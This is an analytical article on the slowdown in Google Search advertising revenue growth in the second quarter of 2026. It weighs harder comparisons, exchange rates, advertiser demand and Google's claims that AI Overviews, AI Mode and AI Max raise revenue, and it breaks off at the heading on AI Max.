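# Why Google Search revenue growth slowed in the second quarter of 2026

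## What Alphabet reported for Google Search in July 2026

Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns more from Google Search advertising than from any other source. On 22 July 2026, it published its results for the second quarter (April to June). Search advertising revenue grew 17% from a year earlier, down from 19% growth in the first quarter. The growth rate had risen in each of the previous four quarters.

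The slowdown was small, but it came after Google had added AI-written answers to search results for a very large number of people. Users who find an answer on the results page may have less reason to click on anything else there, including ads. Whether this contributed to the slowdown depends partly on how Google makes money from searches and what Alphabet counts as Search revenue.

### How a search earns money

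Google Search is free for users, and businesses pay for it through advertising. An advertiser, such as a shop that sells running shoes, picks keywords, which are words and phrases its customers are likely to type, and sets a limit on what it will pay for a click. When someone runs a search that matches, Google's software instantly runs an auction among the advertisers who want to appear. The highest bid does not always win, because Google combines each bid with an estimate of how relevant and useful the ad will be to that user. The winning ads appear on the results page, labeled as sponsored. In most cases the advertiser pays only if the user clicks, and it pays roughly what it needs to beat the advertiser ranked below it.

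Many searches earn Google nothing, because few businesses want to advertise to someone looking up the height of a mountain. Insurers, however, compete hard for a person who types "car insurance quote". Google's search revenue therefore depends on how many searches people make, how many of those end in a click on an ad, and how much advertisers pay for each click.

Suppose 1,000 searches lead to 40 ad clicks, and advertisers pay an average of $1.50 per click. Google earns $60, or six cents per search. If people then make 1,100 searches but still click on 40 ads, Google earns the same $60, but only about five and a half cents per search. The industry calls this average revenue per search "monetization." If search use grows while monetization falls, total revenue can rise or fall.

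Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the detailed quarterly report that a listed US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission, distinguishes two kinds of advertising. Alphabet records revenue from performance ads, which aim at an immediate response, when a user engages with the ad. It records revenue from brand ads, which aim to make a name known, when the ad appears or a user views it. The filing also reports that the number of paid clicks rose 13% and the average cost per click rose 3% in the second quarter.

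### What "Search and other" contains

Alphabet reports Google Search revenue only as part of a line called "Google Search & other", which covers advertising on Google's search pages and on other Google properties, such as Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store. News coverage usually calls the whole line "Search revenue". The revenue table in the 10-Q does not give separate figures for Gmail, Maps or ads that appear next to AI answers.

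Search revenue also includes money from searches that begin outside Google's own products. Many browsers and phones send searches to Google by default, and Google pays the companies behind them for the traffic. Alphabet counts those payments as a cost instead of subtracting them from revenue, so the Search line shows the full amount advertisers paid.

Alphabet reports Search and other separately from its two other advertising lines, YouTube ads and Google Network, which consists of ads that Google places on other companies' websites and apps. Payments for Google One, a plan that gives access to Google's most capable Gemini AI models, go into another line for subscriptions, platforms and devices. So do Google's fees on app sales in the Play store, although ads in the store count as Search and other.

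### AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI Max

Three Google products with similar names come up throughout the discussion of the slowdown, two for people who search and one for advertisers.

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries within Google's ordinary results page. AI Mode is a conversational form of search that answers at length and takes follow-up questions. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said that AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users by July 2026. Google had recently combined it with AI Overviews into a single search experience. AI Mode carries ads. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) describes formats including sponsored links inside AI-written lists and text ads with extra links chosen to suit the conversation.

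AI Max is an optional setting for Google search campaigns that uses AI to match ads to searches beyond the keywords advertisers chose and to adapt the text of the ads. Google released it as a public test in May 2025 and ended the test phase in April 2026. Half a million advertisers had adopted it by the July results, PPC Land reported from the company's call with investors.

### Year-over-year and constant-currency growth

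Shops advertise heavily before Christmas, so Alphabet's revenue tends to be strong in the fourth quarter and weaker in the first. Search and other revenue fell from $63.1 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $60.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, even though that first quarter had the fastest year-over-year growth of the whole period.

Alphabet and its analysts normally use year-over-year growth, the percentage change from the same quarter one year earlier. Search and other revenue was $63,271 million in the second quarter of 2026, up $9,081 million from $54,190 million a year before. That is an increase of 16.8%, which Alphabet rounds to 17%. The earlier figure is the comparison base. If a company did unusually well a year ago, the base is high, and the same increase in revenue produces a lower growth rate.

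Exchange rates affect reported growth, because Alphabet reports in dollars and earns about half its revenue from customers outside the United States. Suppose a French advertiser spends €100 both this year and last. If the euro rises from $1.10 to $1.20 in between, Google's revenue from that advertiser rises 9%, from $110 to $120.

Constant-currency growth removes the effect of exchange rates. In its release for the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet (2026) calculates it by converting the quarter's revenue at the exchange rates of a year earlier and excluding gains and losses on hedging, the financial contracts that protect it against currency movements. Alphabet's revenue before hedging was $110.1 billion in that quarter, 22% higher than a year earlier. Exchange rates added $3.0 billion, and without them growth was 19%. The difference was much larger in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where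 revenue grew 21% as reported but 12% in constant currency.

The two growth rates for Alphabet's total revenue were almost the same in the second quarter, at 24% and 23%. The first-quarter release also breaks the currency adjustment down by region, but it gives no constant-currency figure for "Search and other", so readers have to estimate how much exchange rates helped Search.

### The results of 22 July 2026

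The dollar amounts below come from the 10-Q.

| Revenue | Second quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and other | $54.19 billion | $63.27 billion | +17% |
| YouTube ads | $9.80 billion | $11.06 billion | +13% |
| Google Network (ads on partner sites) | $7.35 billion | $7.30 billion | −1% |
| **All Google advertising** | **$71.34 billion** | **$81.63 billion** | **+14%** |
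| Google Cloud | $13.62 billion | $24.77 billion | +82% |
| **Alphabet as a whole** | **$96.43 billion** | **$119.80 billion** | **+24%** |

The total also includes subscriptions, devices and some smaller businesses. Search and other made up 78% of Google's advertising revenue and 53% of Alphabet's total revenue, so a change in its growth rate matters more to Alphabet than an equal change in any other business. But Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells AI services to businesses, has overtaken it as the largest source of new revenue. Cloud is about two-fifths the size of Search and other, but its revenue grew by $11.1 billion over the year, compared with $9.1 billion for Search and other.

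That is why Alphabet's total revenue growth sped up while Search growth slowed. Alphabet (2026) reported in February that total revenue grew 18% in the last quarter of 2025. That rate rose to 22% in the first quarter of 2026 and 24% in the second, while Cloud growth rose from 63% to 82% between those two quarters.

Search and other was the only one of Alphabet's three advertising lines whose growth slowed. YouTube ad growth rose from 11% to 13%, and the decline in ads on partner sites eased from 4% to 1%. Barbara Ortutay's Associated Press report, *Google's Q2 earnings of $112.11B beat Wall Street's expectations on AI boom* (2026), noted a lift from advertising around the football World Cup, which began in June, especially on YouTube.

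The profit figure in that headline is a poor measure of Alphabet's advertising business. Net income quadrupled from a year earlier mainly because Alphabet's shareholdings in other companies, including SpaceX, had gained in value. Operating income, which excludes such gains, rose 30% to $40.8 billion.

In the 10-Q, Alphabet attributed the $9.1 billion increase in Search and other revenue to three related causes: people made more searches, advertisers spent more, and Google improved the format and delivery of its ads. In that passage, Alphabet did not explain why the percentage growth was lower than in the first quarter.

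### Growth over six quarters

The slowdown is visible only when several quarters are compared. Search Engine Journal, which covers search marketing, made this comparison more clearly than any other trade publication. The table uses figures from Alphabet's quarterly reports, as given in the journal's article *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* (2026).

| Quarter | Search and other revenue | Year-over-year growth | Change in the growth rate |
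|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $50.7 billion | 10% | |
| April–June 2025 | $54.2 billion | 12% | +2 points |
| July–September 2025 | $56.6 billion | 15% | +3 points |
| October–December 2025 | $63.1 billion | 17% | +2 points |
| January–March 2026 | $60.4 billion | 19% | +2 points |
| April–June 2026 | $63.3 billion | 17% | −2 points |

Search revenue was $63.3 billion, the highest of the six quarters and slightly above even the Christmas quarter of 2025. Its growth rate was the same as in that quarter. A year earlier, 12% growth had counted as an acceleration.

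Alphabet's figures in millions of dollars show that Search and other revenue grew 19.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 16.8% in the second. Growth therefore fell by about 2.4 percentage points, slightly more than the rounded percentages suggest. Had growth stayed at 19.1%, Search and other would have brought in about $64.6 billion in the second quarter, which is $1.3 billion, or 2%, more than it did.

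Search and other revenue was $9.1 billion higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a smaller increase than the first quarter's $9.7 billion. The growth rate therefore fell only partly because the same dollar increase is a smaller percentage of a larger business. The usual rise from the first quarter to the second was also smaller, at $2.9 billion in 2026 compared with $3.5 billion in 2025.

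In July, nobody outside the company could tell from one quarter whether growth would pick up again. Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in October that it had fallen further, to 12% in the third quarter, in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*.

### Forecasts and the share price

Before a large company reports earnings, financial data services collect analysts' forecasts and publish an average, known as the consensus. Investors tend to judge results against the consensus as much as against the previous year's results.

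Alphabet's total revenue was 2.3% above the consensus compiled by the data company FactSet, which was $117.06 billion according to Ortutay. Most of the surplus came from Cloud. In *Alphabet postQ*, an analysis for S&P Global, Sourav Kataria (2026) found that Cloud revenue was 10% above a similar consensus, which works out at a little over $2 billion. Total revenue beat the same consensus by 2.2%, or about $2.6 billion, so all the other lines together, including Search, beat the forecasts by only a few hundred million dollars. Kataria called Search's performance "resilient".

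Alphabet's shares rose slightly in the first trading after the announcement but then came under pressure, which Kataria blamed mainly on capital spending. Alphabet had raised its 2026 spending plans from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, largely to build AI infrastructure, and its capital spending in the quarter had exceeded the cash from its operations.

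## What Search Engine Journal and analysts said about the slowdown

Search Engine Journal reported the slowdown in a headline the day after Alphabet's results. Stock analysts mostly cited the 17% growth as good news and did not mention that it had been 19% a quarter earlier. Almost nobody tried to explain the slowdown, with the main exception of Daniel Sparks, who writes for the investment publisher The Motley Fool.

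### Search Engine Journal's article

Matt G. Southern, a senior news writer at Search Engine Journal, published the article on 23 July. He compared results quarter by quarter and noted that revenue was still well above its level a year earlier. Much of the article covers Google's explanation for the 17% growth.

Pichai said in the earnings release that Google's AI features were leading people to search more. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, credited strong results across many types of advertiser, led by retail, and the use of Gemini AI models throughout Google's advertising systems. He also said AI Max was helping advertisers reach searches that had been hard to earn money from. Southern noted that Google did not say how much revenue AI Max or any single advertiser sector had contributed.

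None of this explains why growth slowed. Google also credited AI features in the quarters when growth was speeding up, so they could explain the slowdown only if their effect had weakened. Google did not say the effect had weakened, and Southern did not suggest a cause.

Southern ended the article by asking whether the second quarter was a temporary dip or the start of a period of slower growth. If growth had peaked in the first quarter, Southern wrote, forecasts that assumed further acceleration might need revisiting. In Search Engine Journal's weekly round-up the next day, *Search Growth Slows, Publishers Weigh Leaving Google*, Southern called the slowdown "one data point, not a trend", but also noted that Alphabet had raised its AI spending plans again just as growth slowed slightly in the business it hoped to improve.

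### Did different advertisers drive the growth?

Southern's comparison of the industries behind first- and second-quarter growth needs correcting. Southern wrote that retail led the second-quarter gains, followed by finance, technology, media and entertainment, and that this differed from the first quarter, when Google named retail and finance as the main drivers and said health also contributed. A reader could conclude that the mix of advertisers had shifted and that the shift might explain the slowdown.

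The longer list comes from Schindler's answer to an analyst. In prepared remarks earlier in the call, Schindler said that retail and finance had contributed the most, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Alphabet Inc Earnings Call*. Those were also the two main drivers in the first quarter. The longer list also began with retail, followed by finance, and ended with "and so on". Schindler said in the same answer that all the major sectors had contributed.

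The only difference is therefore among the smaller contributors, where Google mentioned health in the first quarter and technology, media and entertainment in the second. This is weak evidence of any change, because Google could have left health out of a spoken list of examples even if health advertisers had not cut back. Outsiders could check only if Alphabet published revenue by sector.

### Revenue and website traffic

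Many of Search Engine Journal's readers run websites that depend on visits from Google, and Southern warned them not to judge their prospects by Google's revenue. Most of these site owners care more about the unpaid links on the results page, which bring them visitors but don't directly earn Google money. Google's ad revenue can therefore rise while visits to other websites fall.

Southern advised readers to check their own figures in Search Console, Google's free tool for website owners. Google had recently added a report there on AI Overviews and AI Mode, but it counts only impressions (how often a site appears in those features), not clicks.

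Pichai said on the call that AI features in Search were sending billions of clicks to websites every week, but gave no earlier figure for comparison. PPC Land contrasted this with February 2026 research by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. Ahrefs found that the top-ranking page had a 58% lower click-through rate on searches where an AI Overview appeared. Neither figure measures clicks on ads, so neither helps explain why Google's Search revenue growth slowed.

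### What analysts asked on the earnings call

Nine analysts from banks and research firms questioned executives on the quarterly earnings call on 22 July, and none asked why Search growth had slowed.

Minutes before analysts asked their questions, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that Search would face a harder comparison in the third quarter and that exchange rates would turn slightly against the company. No analyst followed up on these comments.

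Most of the questions concerned AI models, chips and capital spending. In AllMind's transcript, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked about the returns on AI investment and the budget for 2027. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked whether Gemini could keep up with the best rival models, and Ross Sandler of Barclays asked whether Google could release models faster. Both of Eric Sheridan's questions, for Goldman Sachs, were about TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and has begun to sell. Mark Shmulik of Bernstein mentioned Search only to ask how Alphabet divided its scarce computing power among Search, model training and Cloud.

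Ron Josey of Citi was the only analyst to ask about Search revenue, and treated the figure as a strength. "We're still growing 17%," Josey said, remarking on Google's size, before asking what lay behind the record use of Search. In reply, Schindler gave the list of sectors and attributed the 17% to many parts of the business working well together and to "very, very deep Gemini integration".

The last analyst on the call asked what could speed up YouTube's revenue growth, which had just accelerated. Nobody asked the same question about Search.

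The forecasts may partly explain this lack of interest. Alphabet had beaten them mostly because of Cloud, and if analysts had already expected Search to grow by roughly 17%, they had little reason to use a question on it.

### Analysts who cited the 17% as good news

Over the following days, several analysts cited Search's 17% growth as evidence that Alphabet's AI spending was paying off. *Alphabet earnings*, a note from the investment research firm Morningstar, described "continued strength in Search" and said that returns on AI were appearing across Alphabet's main businesses. Dave Sekera, the firm's chief US market strategist, said on a podcast on 27 July that Search was "still up 17%" even though Google already controlled so much of the market (Morningstar, *How Alphabet Is Building an End-to-End AI Business*, 2026). Anmuth also cited growth in Search and Cloud as returns on AI spending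 after the call, according to Benzinga's *Alphabet AI Bill Steals Spotlight From Blockbuster Q2 Earnings*.

The figure supports that argument when compared with the second quarter of 2025. Search grew 12% in that quarter and 17% a year later, clearly faster, after Google had added a great deal of AI to its search and advertising products. But growth had been 19% in the first quarter of 2026, and these analysts did not discuss the drop.

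Nate Elliott of the market research firm Emarketer said in AdNews' *Google's search advertising shows 'AI is additive'* (2026) that strong growth in search advertising supported Google's claim that AI adds to search rather than replacing it. The results show that AI had not stopped Google's search business from growing. But they cannot show whether a search with an AI answer earns as much as one without, since total revenue can grow even if revenue per search falls.

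Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* called Search and YouTube "durable", much as Kataria had called Search "resilient". According to Benzinga, Rosenblatt Securities analyst Crockett said that Search had remained stable and that YouTube grew faster partly because of the World Cup. Benzinga's summary gives no explanation for the slower growth in Search.

Benzinga summarized notes from five brokers, and none of the summaries mentions the slowdown. Each summary is only a few sentences long, so the full notes may contain more.

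Some press coverage was equally upbeat. Ortutay of the Associated Press described advertising revenue as "coming in strong". PPC Land wrote in a subheading that search advertising "accelerates", although the paragraph below it correctly reported slower growth than in the first quarter.

### Why the shares fell

Alphabet's shares fell about 7% on 23 July, but commentators did not blame Search. Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* (2026) said there was no clear explanation but offered three guesses. Alphabet's new capital spending plans were well above what analysts expected. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, fell from the first quarter. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative for the first time since Google went public in 2004. Martin, an analyst at Needham, listed similar pressures on the shares and added Alphabet's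 commitments to outside suppliers.

Search growth appeared in this discussion mainly as reassurance. The Motley Fool's *15 Billion Reasons Alphabet Shares Are Sinking After Reporting Strong Earnings Growth* (2026) quoted Rebecca Wettemann, chief executive of the research firm Valoir, as saying that other strong results "should calm some market fears about AI overspending". The article took those results to mean the growth in search, advertising and cloud.

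Keith Bowman (2026) wrote in *ii view*, a commentary for the British investment platform interactive investor, that competition from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot was arguably testing Google's dominance. Bowman presented this as one of several general risks for investors and did not connect it with the second-quarter figures or mention that Search growth had slowed.

After Search revenue growth fell to 12% in the third quarter, fund manager David Wagner said investors needed to see Search "accelerating, not decelerating", according to Huamani.

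### Who offered a cause

Several commentators discussed future Search growth but did not explain the second-quarter slowdown. Kataria relayed Ashkenazi's warning about comparisons and exchange rates in the third quarter, and Crockett noted that advertising trends could soften. PPC Land emphasized the warning most, writing that third-quarter growth rates would face "tougher math regardless of underlying demand".

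Eric Seufert, an advertising analyst, wrote about the results in Mobile Dev Memo's *Alphabet Q2 2026 earnings* (2026). In the comments, a reader asked why some advertisers complained that Google's ads were worse value than they had been years ago. Seufert replied that advertisers with great results had little reason to join such discussions, and that better targeting would push some advertisers out of Google's auctions. For example, a business whose ads match a search only loosely may lose its place to one whose ads match closely. That could explain why some advertisers are unhappy while Google's revenue rises, but Seufert did not offer it as a reason for the slowdown.

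In The Motley Fool's *Google Search Revenue Grew 17% Last Quarter, Down From 19%*, Sparks argued that the Search figure deserved more attention than capital spending or the huge paper gain on Alphabet's investments, and that "almost nobody noticed" it. Sparks thought the slowdown looked more like the result of a harder comparison than of weaker demand. Search revenue had grown 12% in the second quarter of 2025 but only 10% in the first, so growth in the second quarter of 2026 was measured against a stronger period. Sparks calculated that two-year growth was about 31% in both the first and second quarters of 2026.

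Sparks also cited Pichai's statement that AI features were increasing the number of searches, and said Google should see the opposite if it were losing users to AI assistants. This is weaker evidence than the two-year calculation because Pichai gave no figure, and searches could increase even if a growing share of people's questions went to ChatGPT and its rivals.

Sparks acknowledged that if people gradually took their questions to AI assistants, the damage might show up "slowly, then all at once", and that one quarter was not enough to tell whether this was happening. Sparks recommended keeping the shares, which The Motley Fool itself owned and recommended, and watching the two-year figure, with a fall below 31% as the warning sign. Search had grown 15% in the third quarter of 2025, so it would need to grow about 14% in the third quarter of 2026 to keep the two-year figure at 31%.

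## The case that comparisons, exchange rates and advertising demand explain it

Search revenue growth can slow without any change in how people search or in what their searches earn, because the year-earlier quarter was stronger, the dollar moved, or advertisers became more cautious everywhere. Exchange rates fit the second-quarter slowdown best and could account for all of it. The stronger year-earlier quarter, which Sparks pointed to, explains less than it first seems to, and Google's other advertising lines show little sign of weak demand.

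### Growth over two years

Two shops that each sold $100 of goods a day in 2024 and $131 a day in 2026 can have different growth rates for 2026. If the first sold $110 a day in 2025 and the second sold $112, the first grew 19% in 2026 and the second grew 17%, because more of the second shop's growth came a year earlier.

Google Search's first and second quarters look much like these two shops. Sparks's figure of about 31% growth over two years comes from compounding each quarter's growth rates for 2025 and 2026. This gives 1.10 × 1.19 ≈ 1.31 for the first quarter and 1.12 × 1.17 ≈ 1.31 for the second.

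Alphabet's dollar figures, including those from its 2024 results, allow a more exact check.

| Search and other | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2024 | $46,156 million | $48,509 million |
| Revenue in 2025 | $50,702 million | $54,190 million |
| Revenue in 2026 | $60,399 million | $63,271 million |
| Growth in 2025 | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| Growth in 2026 | 19.1% | 16.8% |
| **Growth over two years** | **30.9%** | **30.4%** |

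One-year growth fell 2.4 points in the second quarter, but two-year growth fell only half a point. If two-year growth had stayed at 30.9%, Search revenue would have grown 17.1% in the second quarter of 2026. By this estimate, the harder comparison accounts for about 2.0 of the 2.4 points. The rest amounts to only about $0.2 billion in revenue.

However, 2024 was a leap year, so its first quarter had 91 days, while the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 had 90. The extra day made growth in the first quarter of 2025 look weaker than it was. Revenue per day grew 11.1% in that quarter and 11.7% in the second quarter, which always has 91 days. Growth in the two comparison quarters was therefore more similar than the headline rates of 10% and 12% suggest.

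Measured per day, two-year growth fell from 32.3% in the first quarter of 2026 to 30.4% in the second. On this measure, the harder comparison explains only about 0.7 points of the 2.4-point slowdown.

The two-year method also assumes that faster growth in one year should lead to slower growth in the next. That is reasonable if a one-off event lifted the earlier year, but less so if the growth came from lasting improvements that a company can keep adding to. Steady two-year growth shows that the latest quarter fits a longer trend, but it can't show why growth slowed in the latest year.

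### The rise from the first quarter to the second

Search revenue usually rises from the first quarter to the second. It rose 5.1% in 2024, 6.9% in 2025 and 4.8% in 2026. The 2026 rise was the smallest of the three, which suggests the opposite conclusion from the two-year calculation.

Comparing the quarter-to-quarter rise in revenue in 2026 with the rise in 2025 alone adds no new evidence, because it measures the same slowdown in a different way. If revenue rises less between two quarters than it did a year earlier, year-over-year growth must fall by a matching amount.

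The 2024 figure suggests that 2025 may have been unusually strong. But growth in 2026 was still weaker than in 2024, and adjusting for the leap year widens the gap. In 2025 and 2026, the second quarter had one more day than the first, which alone adds about 1% to revenue. In 2024, both quarters had 91 days. Revenue per day rose 5.1% from the first quarter to the second in 2024, 5.7% in 2025 and 3.6% in 2026.

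Three years are too few to show what a normal rise is, and these figures also reflect changes in exchange rates. The dollar weakened in the spring of 2025, which increased the dollar value of Google's foreign revenue and made that year's rise larger.

### How much exchange rates could explain

Exchange rates helped Alphabet much more in the first quarter of 2026 than in the second. They added $3,005 million to first-quarter revenue, or 3.3% of revenue a year earlier, according to Alphabet's release for that quarter. In the second quarter they added $740 million, or 0.8% (Alphabet, 2026). The boost to Alphabet's growth therefore shrank by about 2.6 percentage points, slightly more than the slowdown in Search growth.

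Neither release gives constant-currency growth for Search alone, but it can be roughly estimated by assuming that exchange rates affected Search as much as they affected Alphabet as a whole.

| | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search growth as reported | 19.1% | 16.8% | −2.4 points |
| Boost from exchange rates, Alphabet as a whole | 3.3 points | 0.8 points | −2.6 points |
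| **Estimated Search growth without the boost** | **15.8%** | **16.0%** | **+0.2 points** |

On this estimate, Search growth did not slow at all. It was about 16% in both quarters.

The result depends on what share of Search revenue comes from outside the United States and in which currencies, and Alphabet publishes neither. If exchange rates affected Search only half as much as they affected Alphabet as a whole, they would explain about 1.3 points of the slowdown and leave 1.1 points unexplained. Exchange rates would explain all of it only if their effect on Search were at least nine-tenths of the company-wide effect.

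Alphabet's filings suggest that the effect was at least that large. In its first-quarter 10-Q, Alphabet (2026) wrote that exchange rates had raised revenue from Search and from subscriptions, platforms and devices, but did not say this about Cloud. In the second-quarter filing, Alphabet (2026) explained Search growth in almost the same words but left out the sentence about exchange rates.

If the whole effect fell on Google Services, the division that contains Search, YouTube and subscriptions, it would have added about 3.9 percentage points to the division's growth in the first quarter and 0.9 in the second. Search growth without that boost would then have risen slightly, from about 15.2% to 15.9%.

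In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi had also said that exchange rates gave Google Services' first-quarter growth a strong boost. Schindler repeated the point when an analyst asked about Search, and called it "important to keep in mind." Ashkenazi forecast that the boost to Alphabet's total revenue growth would shrink from three percentage points to about one in the second quarter, as it did. Anyone who applied that forecast to Search in April could have expected the growth of about 17% that Alphabet reported three months later.

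Revenue by region shows the same effect. These figures cover all of Alphabet's businesses, including Cloud.

| Revenue growth by region | First quarter, reported | Second quarter, reported | First quarter, constant currency | Second quarter, constant currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | 32% | 23% | 32% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 21% | 15% | 12% | 12% |
| Asia-Pacific | 23% | 17% | 22% | 19% |
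| Other Americas | 21% | 23% | 14% | 17% |

In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, reported growth fell by six points, but constant-currency growth did not change. In Asia-Pacific, growth slowed by three points even in constant currency, so exchange rates do not fully explain the slowdown there. The regional totals also include Cloud, which was growing much faster than before, so advertising growth could have slowed even where total growth was steady.

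Paid clicks grew 13% in both quarters, while growth in the average cost per click fell from 5% to 3%. A weaker boost from exchange rates would have this effect, because exchange rates change the dollar price of a click but not the number of clicks. But Alphabet lists several other influences on cost per click, including the countries and devices the clicks come from, so the pattern doesn't prove the currency explanation.

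### Why the two explanations overlap

The harder comparison and the weaker boost from exchange rates both partly reflect the dollar's fall in the spring of 2025, so adding their effects together would count some of the same effect twice. By the simple two-year calculation, the total would be more than four percentage points off growth, almost twice the actual slowdown.

In the first quarter of 2025, a strong dollar took about two percentage points off Alphabet's revenue growth. In the second quarter, Alphabet (2025) reported growth of 14%, or 13% in constant currency, so exchange rates added about one point. The weaker dollar had therefore already raised the revenue that Google had to beat in the second quarter of 2026, and it left less room for exchange rates to lift growth again.

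Exchange rates also make the two-year figures less reliable. They added roughly one point to Alphabet's two-year growth in the first quarter and two points in the second. If they affected Search similarly, its two-year growth without currency effects was somewhat lower in the second quarter than in the first. One-year constant-currency growth is a better measure of what changed in 2026, although it has to be estimated for Search.

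If exchange rates affected Search as much as Alphabet overall, Search growth without currency effects had stopped rising by the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, Search grew 15% and exchange rates added about one point to Alphabet's growth, so Search would have grown about 14% without them. That rate rose to about 16% by the first quarter of 2026 and stayed there in the second. If the whole currency effect instead fell on Google Services, the rate still rose in the second quarter, but by less than a point.

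### Ashkenazi's warning about the third quarter

Ashkenazi warned in July of a harder comparison in the third quarter, when "we will begin lapping an acceleration in Search performance," according to AllMind's transcript. Growth would then be measured against year-earlier figures that already included the acceleration, which Ashkenazi said began in the third quarter of 2025.

Search growth had already risen from 10% to 12% in the second quarter of 2025. Ashkenazi did not explain why the company dated the acceleration one quarter later, but the leap year and exchange rates are a plausible reason. The extra day in early 2024 lowered growth in the first quarter of 2025 by about one point. Exchange rates reduced Alphabet's growth by two points in that quarter and increased it by one in the next. Together, these effects could more than account for the rise in Search growth.

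The next rise, to 15% in the third quarter of 2025, is harder to explain this way, because exchange rates again added about one point and neither year's third quarter had an extra day. Pichai said in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that the number of searches had grown faster than in the previous quarter. Both facts fit Ashkenazi's date.

This weakens the argument that a harder comparison caused the second-quarter slowdown. If the underlying acceleration began in the third quarter of 2025, the second quarter of 2026 was the last with a relatively easy comparison. Ashkenazi's remark was a forecast for the following quarter and does not explain the results Alphabet had just reported.

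Ashkenazi also expected the slight loss from exchange rates in the third quarter to fall mainly on Search and YouTube ads. Both warnings pointed to slower reported growth in Search, even if use of Google and advertisers' demand held up. Kataria found that analysts still raised their forecasts for Alphabet's total third-quarter revenue by 2.2% after the call, mostly because they expected more from Cloud.

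### Was demand for advertising weaker?

Advertisers often cut their budgets when they expect weaker sales. If they had done so in the spring of 2026, Search growth could have slowed even if search ads worked as well as before. In that case, growth at other advertising businesses should have slowed too.

Google's other advertising lines improved, with YouTube ad revenue growing faster and revenue from ads on partner sites falling more slowly. YouTube probably improved by more than its reported growth suggests, because it also had less help from exchange rates.

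YouTube is a useful comparison because much of its growth came from direct-response ads, which, like most search ads, are meant to prompt an immediate response. If businesses had become less willing to pay for such ads, YouTube's ad growth should have weakened too.

The World Cup's boost to advertising complicates the comparison. Ashkenazi gave no figure for it, according to AllMind's transcript. Without the tournament, YouTube ad growth might have been flat or slower. Some advertisers may also have moved money from search ads to video for the tournament, although Alphabet reported no such shift.

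Ad sales at Meta, Amazon and Microsoft would provide a broader test. If ad growth at all three had slowed by a similar amount between the two quarters, exchange rates or tighter advertising budgets would be the likely cause. If their growth had held steady or risen, the slowdown would look more specific to Google Search. Even then, the comparison could not identify the cause, because Meta mainly sells ads on social media and Amazon sells many of its ads to merchants on its own store. Microsoft's Bing is the closest match to Google Search, but it is so much smaller that it could grow quickly without visibly reducing Google's revenue.

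Advertisers could also have moved money to ChatGPT. Its developer, OpenAI, is privately owned and does not file public quarterly accounts that would show its ad revenue. But the slowdown cost Google about $1.3 billion in Search revenue. To explain all of it, ChatGPT would have had to take that much advertising from Google in three months, or more than $5 billion a year. This calculation leaves out the effect of people asking ChatGPT questions instead of Google, which could reduce Google's revenue even if ChatGPT showed them no ads.

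## Google's case that AI features raise search advertising revenue

Even if exchange rates explain the whole slowdown, Search revenue still grew an estimated 16% excluding their effect, and Google gives AI much of the credit for that growth. It argues that people who get AI answers search more often and ask longer questions, which reveal more about what they want. According to Google, Gemini uses that detail to find ads for searches that previously showed none, so advertisers make more sales through Google and spend more there.

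In July 2026 Google gave a figure or a claim for each step of this argument. Most are about how many people use its products or how well ads work for advertisers, not how much Google earns.

### More searches

AI Mode passed a billion monthly users within about nine months of its global expansion. Pichai said in July that AI Mode was increasing the total number of searches, "just like AI Overviews", but did not say by how much.

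Google's most specific figure comes from Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025), where Pichai said that AI Overviews were producing over 10% more searches among the types of search that show them. The effect on all searches was smaller, because many searches show no AI Overview. Pichai did not explain how Google measured the increase.

In October 2025, Alphabet said that growth had sped up in searches overall and in commercial searches, the kind that interest advertisers. In April 2026, Schindler again mentioned growth in commercial searches. Pichai referred only to searches overall in July, though that may just be a matter of phrasing.

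Conversational searches also make the number of searches harder to interpret. Pichai said in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that a significant share of AI Mode searches lead to a follow-up question. If Google counts each follow-up as a search, a person who asks four questions about one vacation adds four searches but books only one vacation.

The "billions of clicks" that Google says its AI features send to websites each week are not a measure of ad revenue.

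### Longer questions and better-matched ads

In April 2025, AI Mode searches were on average twice as long as ordinary ones, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025). By February 2026 they were three times as long. A shop can learn much more about what a customer wants from a search for cushioned shoes for a first marathon, in a wide fitting and under $150, than from a search for "running shoes". But few advertisers would think of bidding on that exact sentence. Google says Gemini can work out what such a search is about and find an ad that fits.

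The possible gain is large because most searches carry no ads. On the April 2026 call, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan said that about 20% of searches had historically carried ads and asked how far Google could raise that share. Schindler did not dispute the figure and replied that "there is upside in that coverage number", according to Alphabet. If the share rose from 20% to 21%, and the added searches earned as much on average as those that already carried ads, Search revenue would rise by 5%. The added searches would probably earn less, since advertisers had shown little interest in them.

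Schindler's evidence in July came from shopping ads, which show a product's picture and price. Schindler said Gemini had brought "a 20% improvement in showing highly relevant ads", according to AllMind's transcript, but did not define "highly relevant" or give the starting level. The improvement should help revenue because users are more likely to click on relevant ads, but the 20% figure does not measure the change in clicks or sales.

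Judging relevance better can also lead Google to show fewer ads. In February, Schindler said Gemini had helped Google show meaningfully fewer irrelevant ads. Google may lose some clicks at first as a result, even if users and advertisers are happier with the ads that remain.

### How AI Max works

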